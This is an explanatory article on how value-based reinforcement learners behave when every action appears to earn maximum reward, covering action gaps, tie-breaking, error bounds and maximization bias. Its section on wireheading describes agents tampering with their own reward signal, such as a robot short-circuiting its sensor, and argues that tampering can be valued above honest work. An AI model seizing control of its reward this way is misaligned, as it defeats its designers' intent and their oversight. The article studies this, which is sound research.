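# What a value-based reinforcement learner does when every action appears to earn maximum reward

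## What it means for every action to look maximally rewarding

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. The program, or *agent*, observes the *state* of its surroundings and picks an *action*. It then receives a number, the *reward*, and observes a new state, and the cycle repeats. In value-based methods, a large family within the field, the agent estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. This works as long as the estimates differ. If reward is at its maximum whatever the agent does, nothing in the rewards makes the estimates differ, and it is not obvious how the agent will behave.

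### A machine with two buttons

A machine has two buttons, left and right. It looks the same after every press, so there is only one state. Pressing left gives a reward of 1, and pressing right gives 0. This is about the smallest problem in which one choice is better than another. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) uses a problem of exactly this form in a proof.

Agents usually count later rewards for less than immediate ones. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.99 if it comes one step later and as about 0.37 if it comes a hundred steps later. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, discounted in this way:

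return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Someone who presses left forever collects G = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … Multiplying G by 0.99 gives the same series without its first term, so G − 0.99G = 1, and G = 1/0.01 = 100. No sequence of rewards can give a higher return, because no single reward exceeds 1. This largest possible return is the *ceiling*. In general, it equals the maximum reward divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, so the same machine has a ceiling of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

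A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the *state value* is the return an agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy. The *action value*, written Q, is more specific: it is the expected return after taking one particular action in that state. The symbol Q* stands for the action value when all later choices are the best possible. For the two buttons,

Q*(left) = 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100

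Q*(right) = 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.

The second figure is for an agent that presses right once and then always presses left. This agent misses only one reward, which is why the figure may seem high for a button that gives none.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) defines the *action gap* as the difference in value between the best action and the second best. On this machine, the gap is 1. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) objects that the gap measures only the value lost by abstaining from the best action "just once". An agent that presses right every time earns nothing, so its shortfall is 100.

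An agent does not begin with these values and has to work them out. The standard tool is the *Bellman update*, which replaces the estimate for an action with the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

new Q(s, a) = r + γ × (highest Q in the next state)

If the next state is random, the update averages over the possible next states. Suppose both estimates start at 0. After one update they are 1 for left and 0 for right, after two updates 1.99 and 0.99, and after a hundred about 63.4 and 62.4, still climbing towards 100 and 99. The gap is already 1 after the first update, so the *greedy policy*, which takes the action with the highest estimate, selects the correct button long before the estimates are correct. In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand set out to explain why practitioners so often see near-optimal behavior despite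 poor value estimates.

In practice, a learner usually moves an estimate only part of the way towards its target at each step. The target itself contains an estimate. Updating towards such a target is called *bootstrapping*, and it can make errors compound. When there are too many states to list in a table, a neural network estimates the values instead and will get some wrong. The difference between a learned action value and the true one is the *approximation error*.

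### When both buttons pay 1

If the machine is rewired so that right also gives a reward of 1, each button brings a reward of 1 followed by a future worth 100. Each button therefore has the value 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, and the gap between them is zero. The same holds for any number of states and actions. If every action in every state earns 1 forever, every policy collects the same rewards, so every state and every action in it has a value of 100.

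The preference disappears because the payouts are equal, not because the values are high. Adding 5 to both payouts of the original machine, so that left pays 6 and right pays 5, raises the values to 600 and 599, but the gap stays at 1 and the learner still prefers left. A cap on reward makes the payouts equal once every action reaches it.

An agent is indifferent between its actions only if the reward stays at the maximum forever, whichever action it takes and whatever follows from it. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and then switches the machine off, so no more reward arrives. Its value is 1, against 100 for the other button, even though both buttons give the maximum reward when pressed.

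### True ties, near ties and false saturation

*Saturation* means that the estimated values of all actions in a state are at or near the ceiling. The term describes the learner's estimates, which can become saturated in several quite different situations. Suppose an agent at the two-button machine estimates a value of 99.98 for left and 99.99 for right. It will press right, but how much that choice matters depends on the buttons' actual rewards.

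| Case | Reward (left, right) | True values | True gap | Loss from always pressing right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True tie | 1, 1 | 100, 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Near tie | 1, 0.999 | 100, 99.999 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| False saturation | 1, 0 | 100, 99 | 1 | 100 |

In a *true tie*, the actions have exactly the same optimal value, so the learner cannot choose wrongly between them, and the small difference between its estimates comes only from its own errors. True ties can also occur below the maximum value. For example, two buttons that each give a reward of 0.3 are both worth 30.

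In a *near tie* the actions differ, but by less than the learner's estimation error. By Farahmand's argument, the greedy choice is safe once the error falls below half the gap. Theorists have built this observation into bounds on lost reward, most recently in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026). With a gap of 0.001, the error would have to be under 0.0005 on a quantity of about 100, or five parts in a million. Few learners are that accurate, but a wrong choice loses little reward. Bellemare and colleagues give an example in which an agent must repeatedly decide whether to eat cake. Eating it gives a reward of 1 at once but half the time leads to a bad state with no way out. They set the numbers so that abstaining is better by a tiny amount ε. An estimate that is off by ε can then produce the worst possible greedy policy, eating cake at every opportunity, yet from the starting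 state this policy loses less than 2ε in total.

*False saturation* is the harmful case, in which the estimates sit at the ceiling although the actions differ materially. Here, one button gives the full reward and the other gives none. A small error is enough to cause it, because the true value of the useless button is 99, only 1% below the ceiling. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would be 999 out of 1,000. An estimate can therefore be accurate to within 1% and still be no help in choosing between actions.

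The estimates are identical in all three cases, but further experience can distinguish them. If pressing right really gives a reward of 0, one press produces a target of 0 + 0.99 × 99.99, or about 98.99. A learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the target lowers the estimate for right to about 99.89, below that of left, and switches to left after that one press. False saturation can last only if something prevents this correction, for instance if training has ended or the network cannot tell the two actions apart. In a near tie, the same press moves the estimate by about a ten-thousandth, and the agent carries on as before.

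### Wireheading and the idle agent

Interest in saturated agents comes largely from the problem of *wireheading*, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal and sets it high. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trace the term to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards such as food. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The observed reward is then at its maximum, while the true reward, the one its designers had in mind, may be zero. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents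 Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent could reach this point by reasoning. It may conclude that its designers wanted the reward itself to be sent, and no observation can prove that conclusion wrong.

An agent that earns maximum reward can still prefer some actions to others, at least if it must keep tampering to keep that reward. Africa and Ting consider an action that yields the maximum reward of 1 whenever the agent takes it, alongside honest actions that yield at most some smaller amount. They prove that the value of tampering exceeds that of every honest action by at least the difference between these rewards. If honest work yields 0.8 per step, the values are 100 and at most 99.8, so the agent clearly prefers tampering. The robot in the shower prefers staying in to stepping out, which would reduce its reward, but as long as the sensor stays wet it has no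 reason to raise its left arm rather than its right.

Intuitions differ on whether an agent with no preference between its actions would stop acting. The essayist Brian Tomasik writes that organisms able to fake their reward signals concentrate on producing more of them "instead of acting effectively in the world", which suggests a passive creature. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* instead describes an agent that would use all the energy it could get to build "a fortress around its camera" and secure the reward. These accounts rest partly on different assumptions about whether the reward is safe. They also tend to conflate two distinct ideas.

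An agent can be *indifferent*, valuing no action above another, without being *inactive*, or doing nothing. A greedy policy has to return an action in every state, even when all the estimates are equal. Textbooks define this policy as taking the action with the highest value, but they often don't specify which action to take when several tie. Farahmand has the agent pick one of them "in an arbitrary deterministic manner". In a working program, the code that makes this choice is the *tie-breaking rule*.

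Suppose the machine gains a third button, marked "wait", which does nothing and, like the others, gives a reward of 1. All three actions now have a value of 100. A program that breaks ties at random will wait about a third of the time. A program that takes the first action on its list will repeat that action forever, so it will wait only if the programmer listed "wait" first. If the designer never provided a "wait" button, the agent has to keep pressing left or right.

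An agent can also be inactive without being indifferent. If "wait" gives a reward of 1 and the other two buttons give 0.9, the agent stands still because it values waiting more, by 0.1. An observer who sees only that the agent is motionless cannot tell whether it prefers waiting or values all three actions equally and happened to choose "wait".

People probably expect a satisfied agent to rest because animals do. Moving uses energy, so an animal rests unless it has a reason to move, such as hunger. An artificial agent has no such default unless its reward function penalizes effort, and in that case the actions no longer all earn maximum reward.

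Evidence on what agents do when every action looks maximally rewarding comes from theorems, the code of reinforcement learning software, measurements on trained and simulated agents, and chess and Go programs in positions where many moves win. There are few direct tests, partly because a task that gives maximum reward for every action leaves nothing to learn. On wireheading, Africa and Ting note that "empirical demonstrations remain limited". One of the closest tests is in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), which gave agents an action that reset the needs behind their reward and found that their choices "stayed near uniform". However, these agents learned action probabilities directly and did not choose by comparing action values.

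## What theory guarantees about greedy choice between nearly equal actions

Most theory of greedy choice concerns how much reward an agent loses because its estimates are slightly wrong. This matters for a saturated agent because its estimates are so close together that small errors can change their order. The results establish how accurate the estimates must be for the agent to choose correctly, and how much reward it can lose if they are less accurate.

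### How much error a greedy choice can absorb

Suppose every estimate in a state is within e of the true action value. Write Q for the estimates and Q* for the true values, and let a be the best action and b any other. The estimate for a is then at least Q*(a) − e, and the estimate for b is at most Q*(b) + e. Subtracting gives

Q(a) − Q(b) ≥ Q*(a) − Q*(b) − 2e.

If a is better than b by more than 2e, the right-hand side is positive, so a also has the higher estimate. The greedy policy therefore picks the best action whenever the action gap exceeds 2e, however many actions there are. If the gap is exactly 2e, the two estimates can be equal, in which case the choice depends on the tie-breaking rule.

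The same inequality limits the loss from a wrong choice. The greedy policy picks b only if Q(b) is at least as high as Q(a), and in that case b is worse than a by at most 2e. Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) note in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* that when the gap is small, the agent is more likely to confuse the two actions but loses less by doing so.

A larger error does not necessarily cause a mistake. After a hundred updates on the original two-button machine, each estimate was 36.6 below its true value, more than seventy times what the condition allows. The greedy choice was still correct because the two errors were equal and cancelled in the comparison. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026) make this point more generally in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*. A greedy policy uses action values only to compare actions, so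 the estimates can be far off and still produce good choices if the errors are similar across actions.

### What repeated mistakes cost

The limit of 2e applies to a single wrong choice followed by perfect play. An agent with faulty estimates goes on using them, so its losses add up. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that the total cannot exceed

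2e / (1 − γ).

Dimitri Bertsekas had published a slightly looser version in 1987. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* contain a short proof for action values, given here in outline. Let L be the largest loss from any state, and consider a state where the agent loses that much. It loses at most 2e through its choice there, and at most L from the next state onwards, discounted by one step. So L ≤ 2e + γL, and rearranging gives the bound.

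With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200 times the error. An agent can lose this much on the two-button machine. Suppose both estimates are 99.5, each off by 0.5, and the tie-breaking rule favors the button that pays nothing. The agent then presses that button forever and loses 100, which equals the bound of 2 × 0.5 / 0.01.

This is a case of false saturation. The errors have to be small compared with the reward at stake in a single step, which is only 1% of the ceiling, so estimates within about 0.5% of the truth are not accurate enough.

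Computing e requires the true values, which are unknown in practice, but Singh and Yee describe a way to bound it. If another Bellman update would change the estimated state values by at most d, those estimates are within d/(1 − γ) of the true values. The resulting guarantee is often weak. With γ = 0.99, a largest change of 0.01 allows an error of 1 and hence a loss of up to 200, which is twice the ceiling, so the guarantee excludes no possible loss.

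### Problems in which small gaps are rare

Agents usually do much better than the worst case. Farahmand illustrates this with a random walk along a line of 500 states, with γ = 0.95. After k rounds of updates, the largest error in the estimates was roughly proportional to 0.95ᵏ, but the lost reward fell faster, roughly in proportion to 0.95 to the power 1.85k. At those rates, fifty rounds reduce the error to about 8% of its initial size and the loss to about 1%.

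The explanation is that the worst case requires a small gap in every state the agent visits. Farahmand's theorem replaces this with an assumption about how common small gaps are. If X is a state drawn at random from those that the optimal policy visits in the long run, then for every t > 0,

probability that 0 < gap(X) ≤ t is at most c × t^ζ.

Here c is a constant, and a higher exponent ζ (zeta) means fewer states with small gaps. If the gaps are spread evenly from 0 to 1, for instance, a fraction t of the states have a gap of t or less, so c = 1 and ζ = 1. With ζ = 0 and c = 1, the condition always holds, because no probability exceeds 1.

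For problems with two actions, Farahmand proves that the average loss is at most

c × C × (2e)^(1+ζ),

where e is the largest error in any state. The factor C allows for the possibility that the greedy policy leads the agent to different states than the optimal policy would. If every policy visited the same states equally often, C would be 1/(1 − γ).

The main step of the proof is to sort states by their gap. The agent loses nothing where the gap exceeds 2e, because it chooses correctly, or where the gap is zero, because either choice is right. Where the gap is positive but at most 2e, it may choose wrongly and lose up to 2e, but such states make up at most c(2e)^ζ of the total. Multiplying the maximum loss by this maximum share gives c(2e)^(1+ζ), and C accounts for how losses accumulate over time.

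With c = 1, ζ = 1 and C = 100, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.04 on the average loss, compared with 2 under the general bound. Halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound is weaker if only the average error is small. For root-mean-square error with ζ = 1, the exponent on the error drops from 2 to 4/3.

*Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Kallus and Uehara, 2021) extends the result to any finite number of actions. It uses the difference in value between the best action and the best suboptimal action. If three buttons are worth 100, 100 and 99, the ordinary action gap is 0, but this difference is 1. If the agent's value estimates all have errors below 0.5, it is certain to press one of the two buttons worth 100, although the theory does not determine which.

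The prediction was also tested on a simulated problem with two actions, where action values were fitted to between 64 and 512 recorded transitions, 70 times for each amount of data. Earlier theory guaranteed only that the loss would shrink at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of transitions. In the simulation it shrank roughly as 1/n, with a fitted exponent of −0.96. This fits the theorem with an exponent of 1, because the estimation error shrinks as 1/√n and the loss scales with the square of that error.

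These faster rates don't help much when nearly every state is a near tie. If the gap is 0.001 everywhere, then every state has a positive gap of at most 0.001, so with ζ = 1 the constant c must be at least 1,000. The theorem then improves on the general bound only when 2e is below 0.001, where the agent already chooses correctly in every state.

If the action is a continuous quantity, such as a price or a steering angle, there is usually no gap between the best action and the rest, because actions very close to the best one are almost as good. Wang and colleagues instead consider how steeply the value falls away from the best action and how smoothly the error varies between neighboring actions. If the value falls with the square of the distance from the best action and the error changes at most in proportion to that distance, the loss can shrink as 1/n, provided that states where the value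 falls more slowly are rare enough. When all actions have the same value, there is no such fall to measure because every action is best.

### How the bounds handle exact ties

Farahmand's condition covers only action gaps greater than zero, so it excludes states in which the actions tie exactly. If the actions tie in every state, no state has a small positive gap, and the condition holds with any exponent. The loss is then zero however poor the estimates are.

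As Farahmand and colleagues note, every problem satisfies the condition with an exponent of zero, including problems with large gaps. Their definition therefore doesn't support their claim that an exponent of zero makes the actions equally good in every state. They call such problems "boring" for that reason, and add that trying to control them is futile. They are right that there is nothing to control when the actions are tied in every state.

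Ties cause more trouble during training, when the agent acts on estimates that are still changing. Kolomeytsev's *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, from September 2026, analyzes this case. The method it covers trains a network to estimate state values, then uses a predictive model to compute action values from them. A frozen copy of the network supplies the training targets while the working network keeps changing. If the scores the agent acts on differ from the frozen action values by at most Λ (lambda), the 2e argument applies with Λ in place of e.

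Kolomeytsev's condition limits how often small gaps, including ties, occur in the frozen estimates. For every u > 0, the share of states with a gap of u or less must be at most K × u^α, where K is a constant and α (alpha) plays the role of Farahmand's ζ. If α is positive, this limit approaches zero as u does, so almost no state can have an exact tie at any stage of training. If every action earned maximum reward, the condition would hold only if errors in the frozen estimates happened to give the actions different values.

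To allow for ties in the true values, Kolomeytsev counts them separately. Let τ (tau) be the share of states in which the optimal action values tie, and let δ (delta) be the largest difference between the frozen action values and the true ones. If states with small positive gaps are rare in Farahmand's sense, with constant K and exponent α, the average error from choosing the wrong action is at most

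2Λ × [τ + K(2Λ + 2δ)^α].

If there are no ties and δ is at most a fixed multiple of Λ, this bound shrinks as Λ^(1+α). Ties leave a term of 2Λτ, which only halves when the acting error halves, so the benefit of small gaps being rare largely disappears.

Ties worsen the bound, even though choosing between tied actions loses no reward, because Kolomeytsev measures each choice against the frozen estimates. These may rank one action above another even when their true values are equal, and picking the lower-ranked one introduces an error into the next update. The extra term limits this error.

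Kolomeytsev also proves that 1 + α is the best possible exponent for a single step. The proof constructs a range of states in which the gap between two actions grows steadily from zero. A small error in the values of the states these actions lead to then reverses the choice exactly where the gap is below 2Λ, and the resulting average error shrinks at the rate in the bound. Whether the bound on total loss over a whole training run is equally tight remains a separate problem.

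Another construction shows that longer training does not always help. In a three-step problem, the agent's reward model is off by η at two actions, and there are no other sources of error. The loss can stay arbitrarily close to 2γη however long training continues, because the agent keeps choosing actions with the same faulty model.

### Equally good policies

When all actions are exactly tied in every state, every policy is optimal, so a bound on lost reward doesn't narrow down which policy the agent will follow. Hu and colleagues state that their results hold for any tie-breaking rule, so such results don't determine which of the tied actions an agent will take.

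*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) defines the *null space* of a policy as the set of all policies that have the same value as it does in every state. Its examples include pressing different movement buttons while a game character is falling, when they have no effect, and reaching the same place by going up then left or left then up. The paper measures the size of a null space by its *diameter*, the largest share of states in which two of its policies choose different actions.

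The null space of an optimal policy contains every policy that always picks one of the best actions. If there are ten states with three tied actions in each, it contains 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic policies and every random mixture of them. One of these policies always presses left and another always presses right, so the diameter of the set, the largest distance between any two of its policies, is 1, the maximum. If one of the three actions is "wait", the set also includes a policy that always waits.

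An agent can therefore change its behavior completely without any change in its score. Schaul and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the game-playing agents they measured could keep changing their preferred actions while still performing well.

Policies with the same value can become unequal if the environment changes. Suppose two buttons both pay 1, but one depends on a part that is starting to wear out. Pressing either is equally good today, but a slight drop in one payout would make the other button better. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (Wei, 2025) studies a statistical form of this problem. The best achievable return is well defined even if several policies attain it, but standard methods for putting a confidence interval around it can fail when small changes in the environment would affect those policies differently.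 One of Wei's applications is an app for reducing drinking, which chooses each day between sending no notification, a standard one or a new one.

### A neglected reward source

Two actions can have nearly equal values even when the difference between them matters a great deal to an observer. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step from a source that needs upkeep. It can tend the source or neglect it, and both actions bring the same immediate reward. A tended source never fails, but each step of neglect has a 0.0001 chance of breaking the source and ending all later reward.

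With γ = 0.99, always tending the source is worth 100. Neglecting it once and tending it from then on is worth

1 + 0.99 × 0.9999 × 100 = 99.9901.

The action gap is 0.0099, or about one part in 10,000. The 2e condition guarantees the correct choice only if the agent's errors are below 0.00495. If the estimate for tending is 0.005 too low and the estimate for neglect is 0.005 too high, they come to 99.9950 and 99.9951, and the agent neglects the source. Some low-precision number formats would round away a gap this small.

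The agent faces the same choice with the same estimates at the next step, so it keeps neglecting the source. If V is the value of doing this permanently, then V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.9999 × V, which gives V = 99.02. Permanent neglect therefore reduces value by about 0.98, which is 99 times the loss from a single lapse and close to the worst-case bound of 2 × 0.005 / 0.01 = 1.

In discounted terms, that is still less than 1% of the ceiling, but the source has about a 63% chance of failing within 10,000 steps and has almost certainly failed after 100,000. The discounted figure is so small because a discount factor of 0.99 gives almost no weight to anything more than a few hundred steps away. Singh and Yee warned about this kind of discrepancy, using the example of a task whose only purpose is to reach a goal. With enough discounting, a policy that never reaches the goal can have nearly the same value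 as one that goes straight there.

The cost of the habit depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Ceiling | Cost of neglecting once | Cost of always neglecting | Share of ceiling lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0009 | 0.009 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 0.98% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.0999 | 90.8 | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.9999 | 5,000 | 50% |

A single lapse forfeits about 0.01% of the ceiling, however far ahead the agent looks. If the agent's estimates are accurate to a fixed percentage, looking further ahead therefore doesn't help it detect the danger, even though much more reward is at stake.

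Experience corrects this mistake only slowly. If the agent already values the state correctly at 100, a step of neglect produces an update target of 100, the same as tending, except once in 10,000 times, when the source fails and the target is 1. To estimate the average target with a standard error of 0.005, the agent would need about 39,000 trials, including around four failures. In a simulator it could restart after each failure, but an agent with a single source would lose all later reward at the first one.

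### Pricing a lapse and pricing a habit

Repeatedly choosing a slightly worse action can lose far more value than the action gap, because Q* measures the value of a single deviation followed by optimal play. The cake example from Bellemare and colleagues shows this. Abstaining forever is worth 0. Eating earns a reward of 1 but brings an even chance of landing in the bad state, which has a value of −2(1 + ε)/γ. After discounting, that chance lowers the expected return by 1 + ε. Eating once and abstaining ever after is therefore worth −ε, and the action gap is ε.

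No fixed rule for choosing actions has the value −ε in this state, because a rule that says to eat cake applies again whenever the agent returns. The agent returns half the time, so the value V of always eating satisfies V = −ε + (γ/2)V, which gives V = −ε/(1 − γ/2). With γ = 0.99, V is about −1.98ε.

Repetition only doubles the cost of eating cake, but it multiplies the cost of neglect by 99. The difference comes from how often the agent gets to repeat its mistake. When the agent either faces the same choice again or ends up somewhere its policy no longer matters,

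cost of habit = action gap / (1 − γ × chance of facing the same choice again).

That chance is one half for the cake eater, whose habit soon puts it in the bad state. For the agent that neglects its reward source, the chance is 0.9999 at each step, so the small losses keep adding up until discounting makes them negligible.

Bellemare and colleagues propose a gap-increasing operator that modifies the update by assuming the agent will repeat its action whenever it returns to the same state. Applied to the neglected source, it would lower the value of neglect from 99.9901 to 99.02 and widen the gap from 0.0099 to 0.98, which is far too large for errors of 0.005 to obscure.

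## How learning moves the estimated values of equally good actions

Bounds on lost reward take the errors in the estimates as given, but when actions are truly tied, the agent's behavior depends on how its learning rule produces those errors. The same rule can push the estimated values of two equally good actions far apart or make them alternate in which is higher. The starting values alone can determine which happens.

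### Starting below the ceiling

For example, take the machine on which both buttons always give a reward of 1, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the ceiling is 10. The learner is *tabular*, meaning that it stores a separate estimate for each button. After each press, it moves that button's estimate halfway towards the target (a *step size* of 0.5) and leaves the other unchanged. This is *Q-learning*, the standard algorithm for learning action values from experience. The learner always presses the button with the higher estimate, and presses left if the two are equal.

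Both estimates start at 0. The first press of left has a target of 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, which raises left's estimate to 0.5. The second has a target of 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, which raises it to 0.975. Because left now has the higher estimate, the learner keeps pressing it and never presses right, whose estimate stays at 0.

Each press closes 5% of the remaining distance to the ceiling, so after n presses the estimate for left is

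10 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

The estimate for left passes 9 after 45 presses and reaches 9.94 after 100, leaving a gap of almost 10 between two buttons of equal value. On the original machine, where right gave no reward, the true gap was only 1. The size of an estimated gap is therefore poor evidence of a real difference. This gap comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule at the first press. It does no harm as long as both buttons give a reward of 1, but if someone rewired right to give 5, the learner would never press it and so would never update its estimate.

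### Starting above the ceiling

If both estimates start at 12 and nothing else changes, the first press of left has a target of 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, which lowers left's estimate to 11.9. Right now has the higher estimate, so the learner presses it next, and its estimate also falls to 11.9.

| Press | Start at 0: button | Left | Right | Start at 12: button | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
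| 1 | left | 0.5 | 0 | left | 11.9 | 12 |
| 2 | left | 0.975 | 0 | right | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 3 | left | 1.426 | 0 | left | 11.805 | 11.9 |
| 4 | left | 1.855 | 0 | right | 11.805 | 11.805 |

The learner keeps alternating between the buttons while both estimates fall towards 10. After 100 presses, both are about 10.15. The learner switches because each press lowers an estimate that started too high, which makes the other button look better. If the estimates had started too low, each press would raise the pressed button's estimate, and the learner would keep pressing the same button.

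With unequal starting values, the learner can show both patterns. If the estimates start at 12 for left and 11 for right, it presses left 14 times, until the left estimate drops below 11, and then begins to alternate. If they start at 12 and 8, it always presses left, because the left estimate never falls below 10. If both start at 10, neither estimate changes, and the tie-breaking rule determines every press.

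Whether a starting value is too high or too low depends on the numbers the designer assigns to rewards. Suppose both buttons always give a reward of −1 instead of 1. Their true values are then −10, so a starting value of 0 is too high and the learner alternates between them. Subtracting 2 from every reward therefore makes a learner that repeated one button use both, even though the buttons are still equally good.

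### How exploration closes the gap

Many learners occasionally take an action they do not rate highest. Under the common *ε-greedy* rule, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise takes the one it rates highest. With two buttons and ε = 0.1, it presses the lower-rated button 5% of the time.

Suppose the estimate for left has reached 10 and the estimate for right is still 0. An exploratory press of right has a target of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so with a step size of 0.5, each one halves the gap. Ten such presses shrink the gap to just under 0.01, which takes about 200 presses in total, counting both actions. The false gap keeps shrinking, but the estimate for right never passes the estimate for left because it approaches 10 from below. A learner that stopped exploring at this point would still press left every time.

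During early exploration, trying right one press earlier or later can change which button the learner favors, possibly for the rest of training. If the learner tries right immediately after its first press of left, the target is 1.45 and the estimate for right rises to 0.725, above left's 0.5. If it presses left a second time before trying right, the estimate for right rises only to 0.939, just below left's 0.975.

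### When the updates do not follow the agent's choices

The learner that started at 0 kept choosing the same action because its choices determined which estimate it updated. An appendix to "The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" by Schaul and colleagues describes two actions whose updates don't depend on the learner's choices. Their true values are nearly identical, and their estimates start close together and far below those values. If updates alternate between the actions, the one updated last always has the higher estimate, so the greedy action can change at every update. The number of changes can be made arbitrarily large by making the steps small enough.

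The same thing happens on the tied machine. If both estimates start at 0 and updates alternate between the buttons, left rises to 0.5, right to 0.725, left to 1.076 and right to 1.347, so the button with the higher estimate changes after every update. With the same buttons and starting values, a learner that updates only its own greedy choice never switches to the other button.

Many deep learning agents fall between these cases. The deep Q-network (DQN), for example, estimates action values with a neural network and learns from random samples of stored past experience. The store may contain many presses of a button that the agent no longer favors, and updates from those presses can make that button's estimated value the highest again.

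The assumption that an update leaves other estimates unchanged also fails for neural networks. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) describes how each round of training shifts a network's outputs for inputs outside the current batch. This can narrow a false gap without removing it. Suppose each press of left raised the estimate for right by 90% as much as it raised the estimate for left. Right would then end up at 9 instead of 0, still below left's 10, so a greedy learner would never press it.

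### The highest of several noisy estimates

Now suppose the estimates contain random error. Two buttons are worth 100 each, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. The higher estimate is 101 three times out of four and 99 otherwise, so it averages 100.5 even though each estimate is correct on average. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in its targets, so this upward error, called *maximization bias*, enters every update.

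Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bias for errors spread evenly between −e and e. If n actions have the same value, the target is too high on average by

γ × e × (n − 1)/(n + 1).

Before discounting, the bias is a third of e for two actions and about nine tenths of e for 18. They also showed that the bias is largest when the true values are tied and disappears once the best action leads by more than 2e. They therefore expected little bias in games, where the number of good moves is often small, but that reasoning does not cover a position in which nearly every move wins.

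A later theorem does without assumptions about how the errors arise. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, consider a state in which all m actions have the same true value. The errors in the estimates sum to zero, and their average square is C, which is above zero. The highest estimate is then too high by at least

√(C/(m − 1)).

With two actions, one estimate must be too high by exactly as much as the other is too low. With more actions, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by the least when all but one of the estimates are slightly too high and the last is far too low. This minimum excess shrinks as actions are added, but the typical excess grows when the errors are random and independent.

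A machine that always pays exactly 1 has no randomness in its rewards, so any errors in the estimated values must have another cause. van Hasselt and colleagues show that approximation alone can produce them. In their example, ten actions have the same value as each other in every state, but that value varies between states. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact values at a different selection of states. At almost every state, the highest of the ten curves lay above the true value.

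This evidence applies less directly to an agent for which every action in every state is worth 100. A network can represent those values by always outputting 100, so its errors might disappear with enough training. Lasting errors are more plausible if the agent also encounters states with other values, which the network must fit too.

### How estimates can settle above the ceiling

If the errors do last, bootstrapping multiplies the bias. In one worked example, a machine has 18 buttons that all pay 1, and the discount factor is 0.99, so the maximum return is 100. The learner replaces all 18 estimates with their targets in every round, and each new estimate gets an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02.

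The highest of 18 such errors averages 1.82 standard deviations, or about 0.036. If M is the average level at which the highest estimate settles, then

M = 1 + 0.99M + 0.036,

which gives M ≈ 103.6. The average estimate for a single button settles only 0.036 lower, so it also rounds to 103.6. Errors of about 0.02% of the true value have pushed every estimate 3.6% above it, to a level that no sequence of rewards could justify. With two buttons and the same errors, the estimates would settle near 101.1. A program that clipped its estimates at the ceiling would prevent this, but it would also turn many of them into exact ties.

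Thrun and Schwartz saw impossible values of this kind when they trained a simulated robot to reach a goal. The largest reward was 1, which also capped the true values, but with one type of network the learned values were often too high by 10 or more.

The bias raises the estimated values of all actions in a tied state equally, so it doesn't favor any of them, but it can affect how the agent chooses between states. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single button and another to a room with 18, and every button gives a reward of 1 forever. With the errors assumed above, the learner values the first room at about 100 and the second at about 103.6, so it prefers the second. It would still prefer the second room if those 18 buttons gave only 0.97, because it would estimate that room's value at about 100.6 when the true value is 97.

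*Unifying Value Iteration, Advantage Learning, and Dynamic Policy Programming* (Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) describes a small simulation of a similar choice. One option led to a state with 100 actions, whose rewards averaged −0.1 each but varied a lot at random, while the other led to no loss. Ordinary value updates showed maximization bias in this simulation.

A roulette experiment in van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* shows how large the effect can become. The learner could place any of 170 bets of $1 or walk away. Nearly all the bets had the same expected loss, 5.3 cents, so walking away was the best action by a small margin. With one of the two step-size schedules tried, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67 after 100,000 rounds of updates with a discount factor of 0.95. It correctly valued the bets almost equally, but it valued all of them far above walking away,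 so a greedy agent using these estimates would never stop betting.

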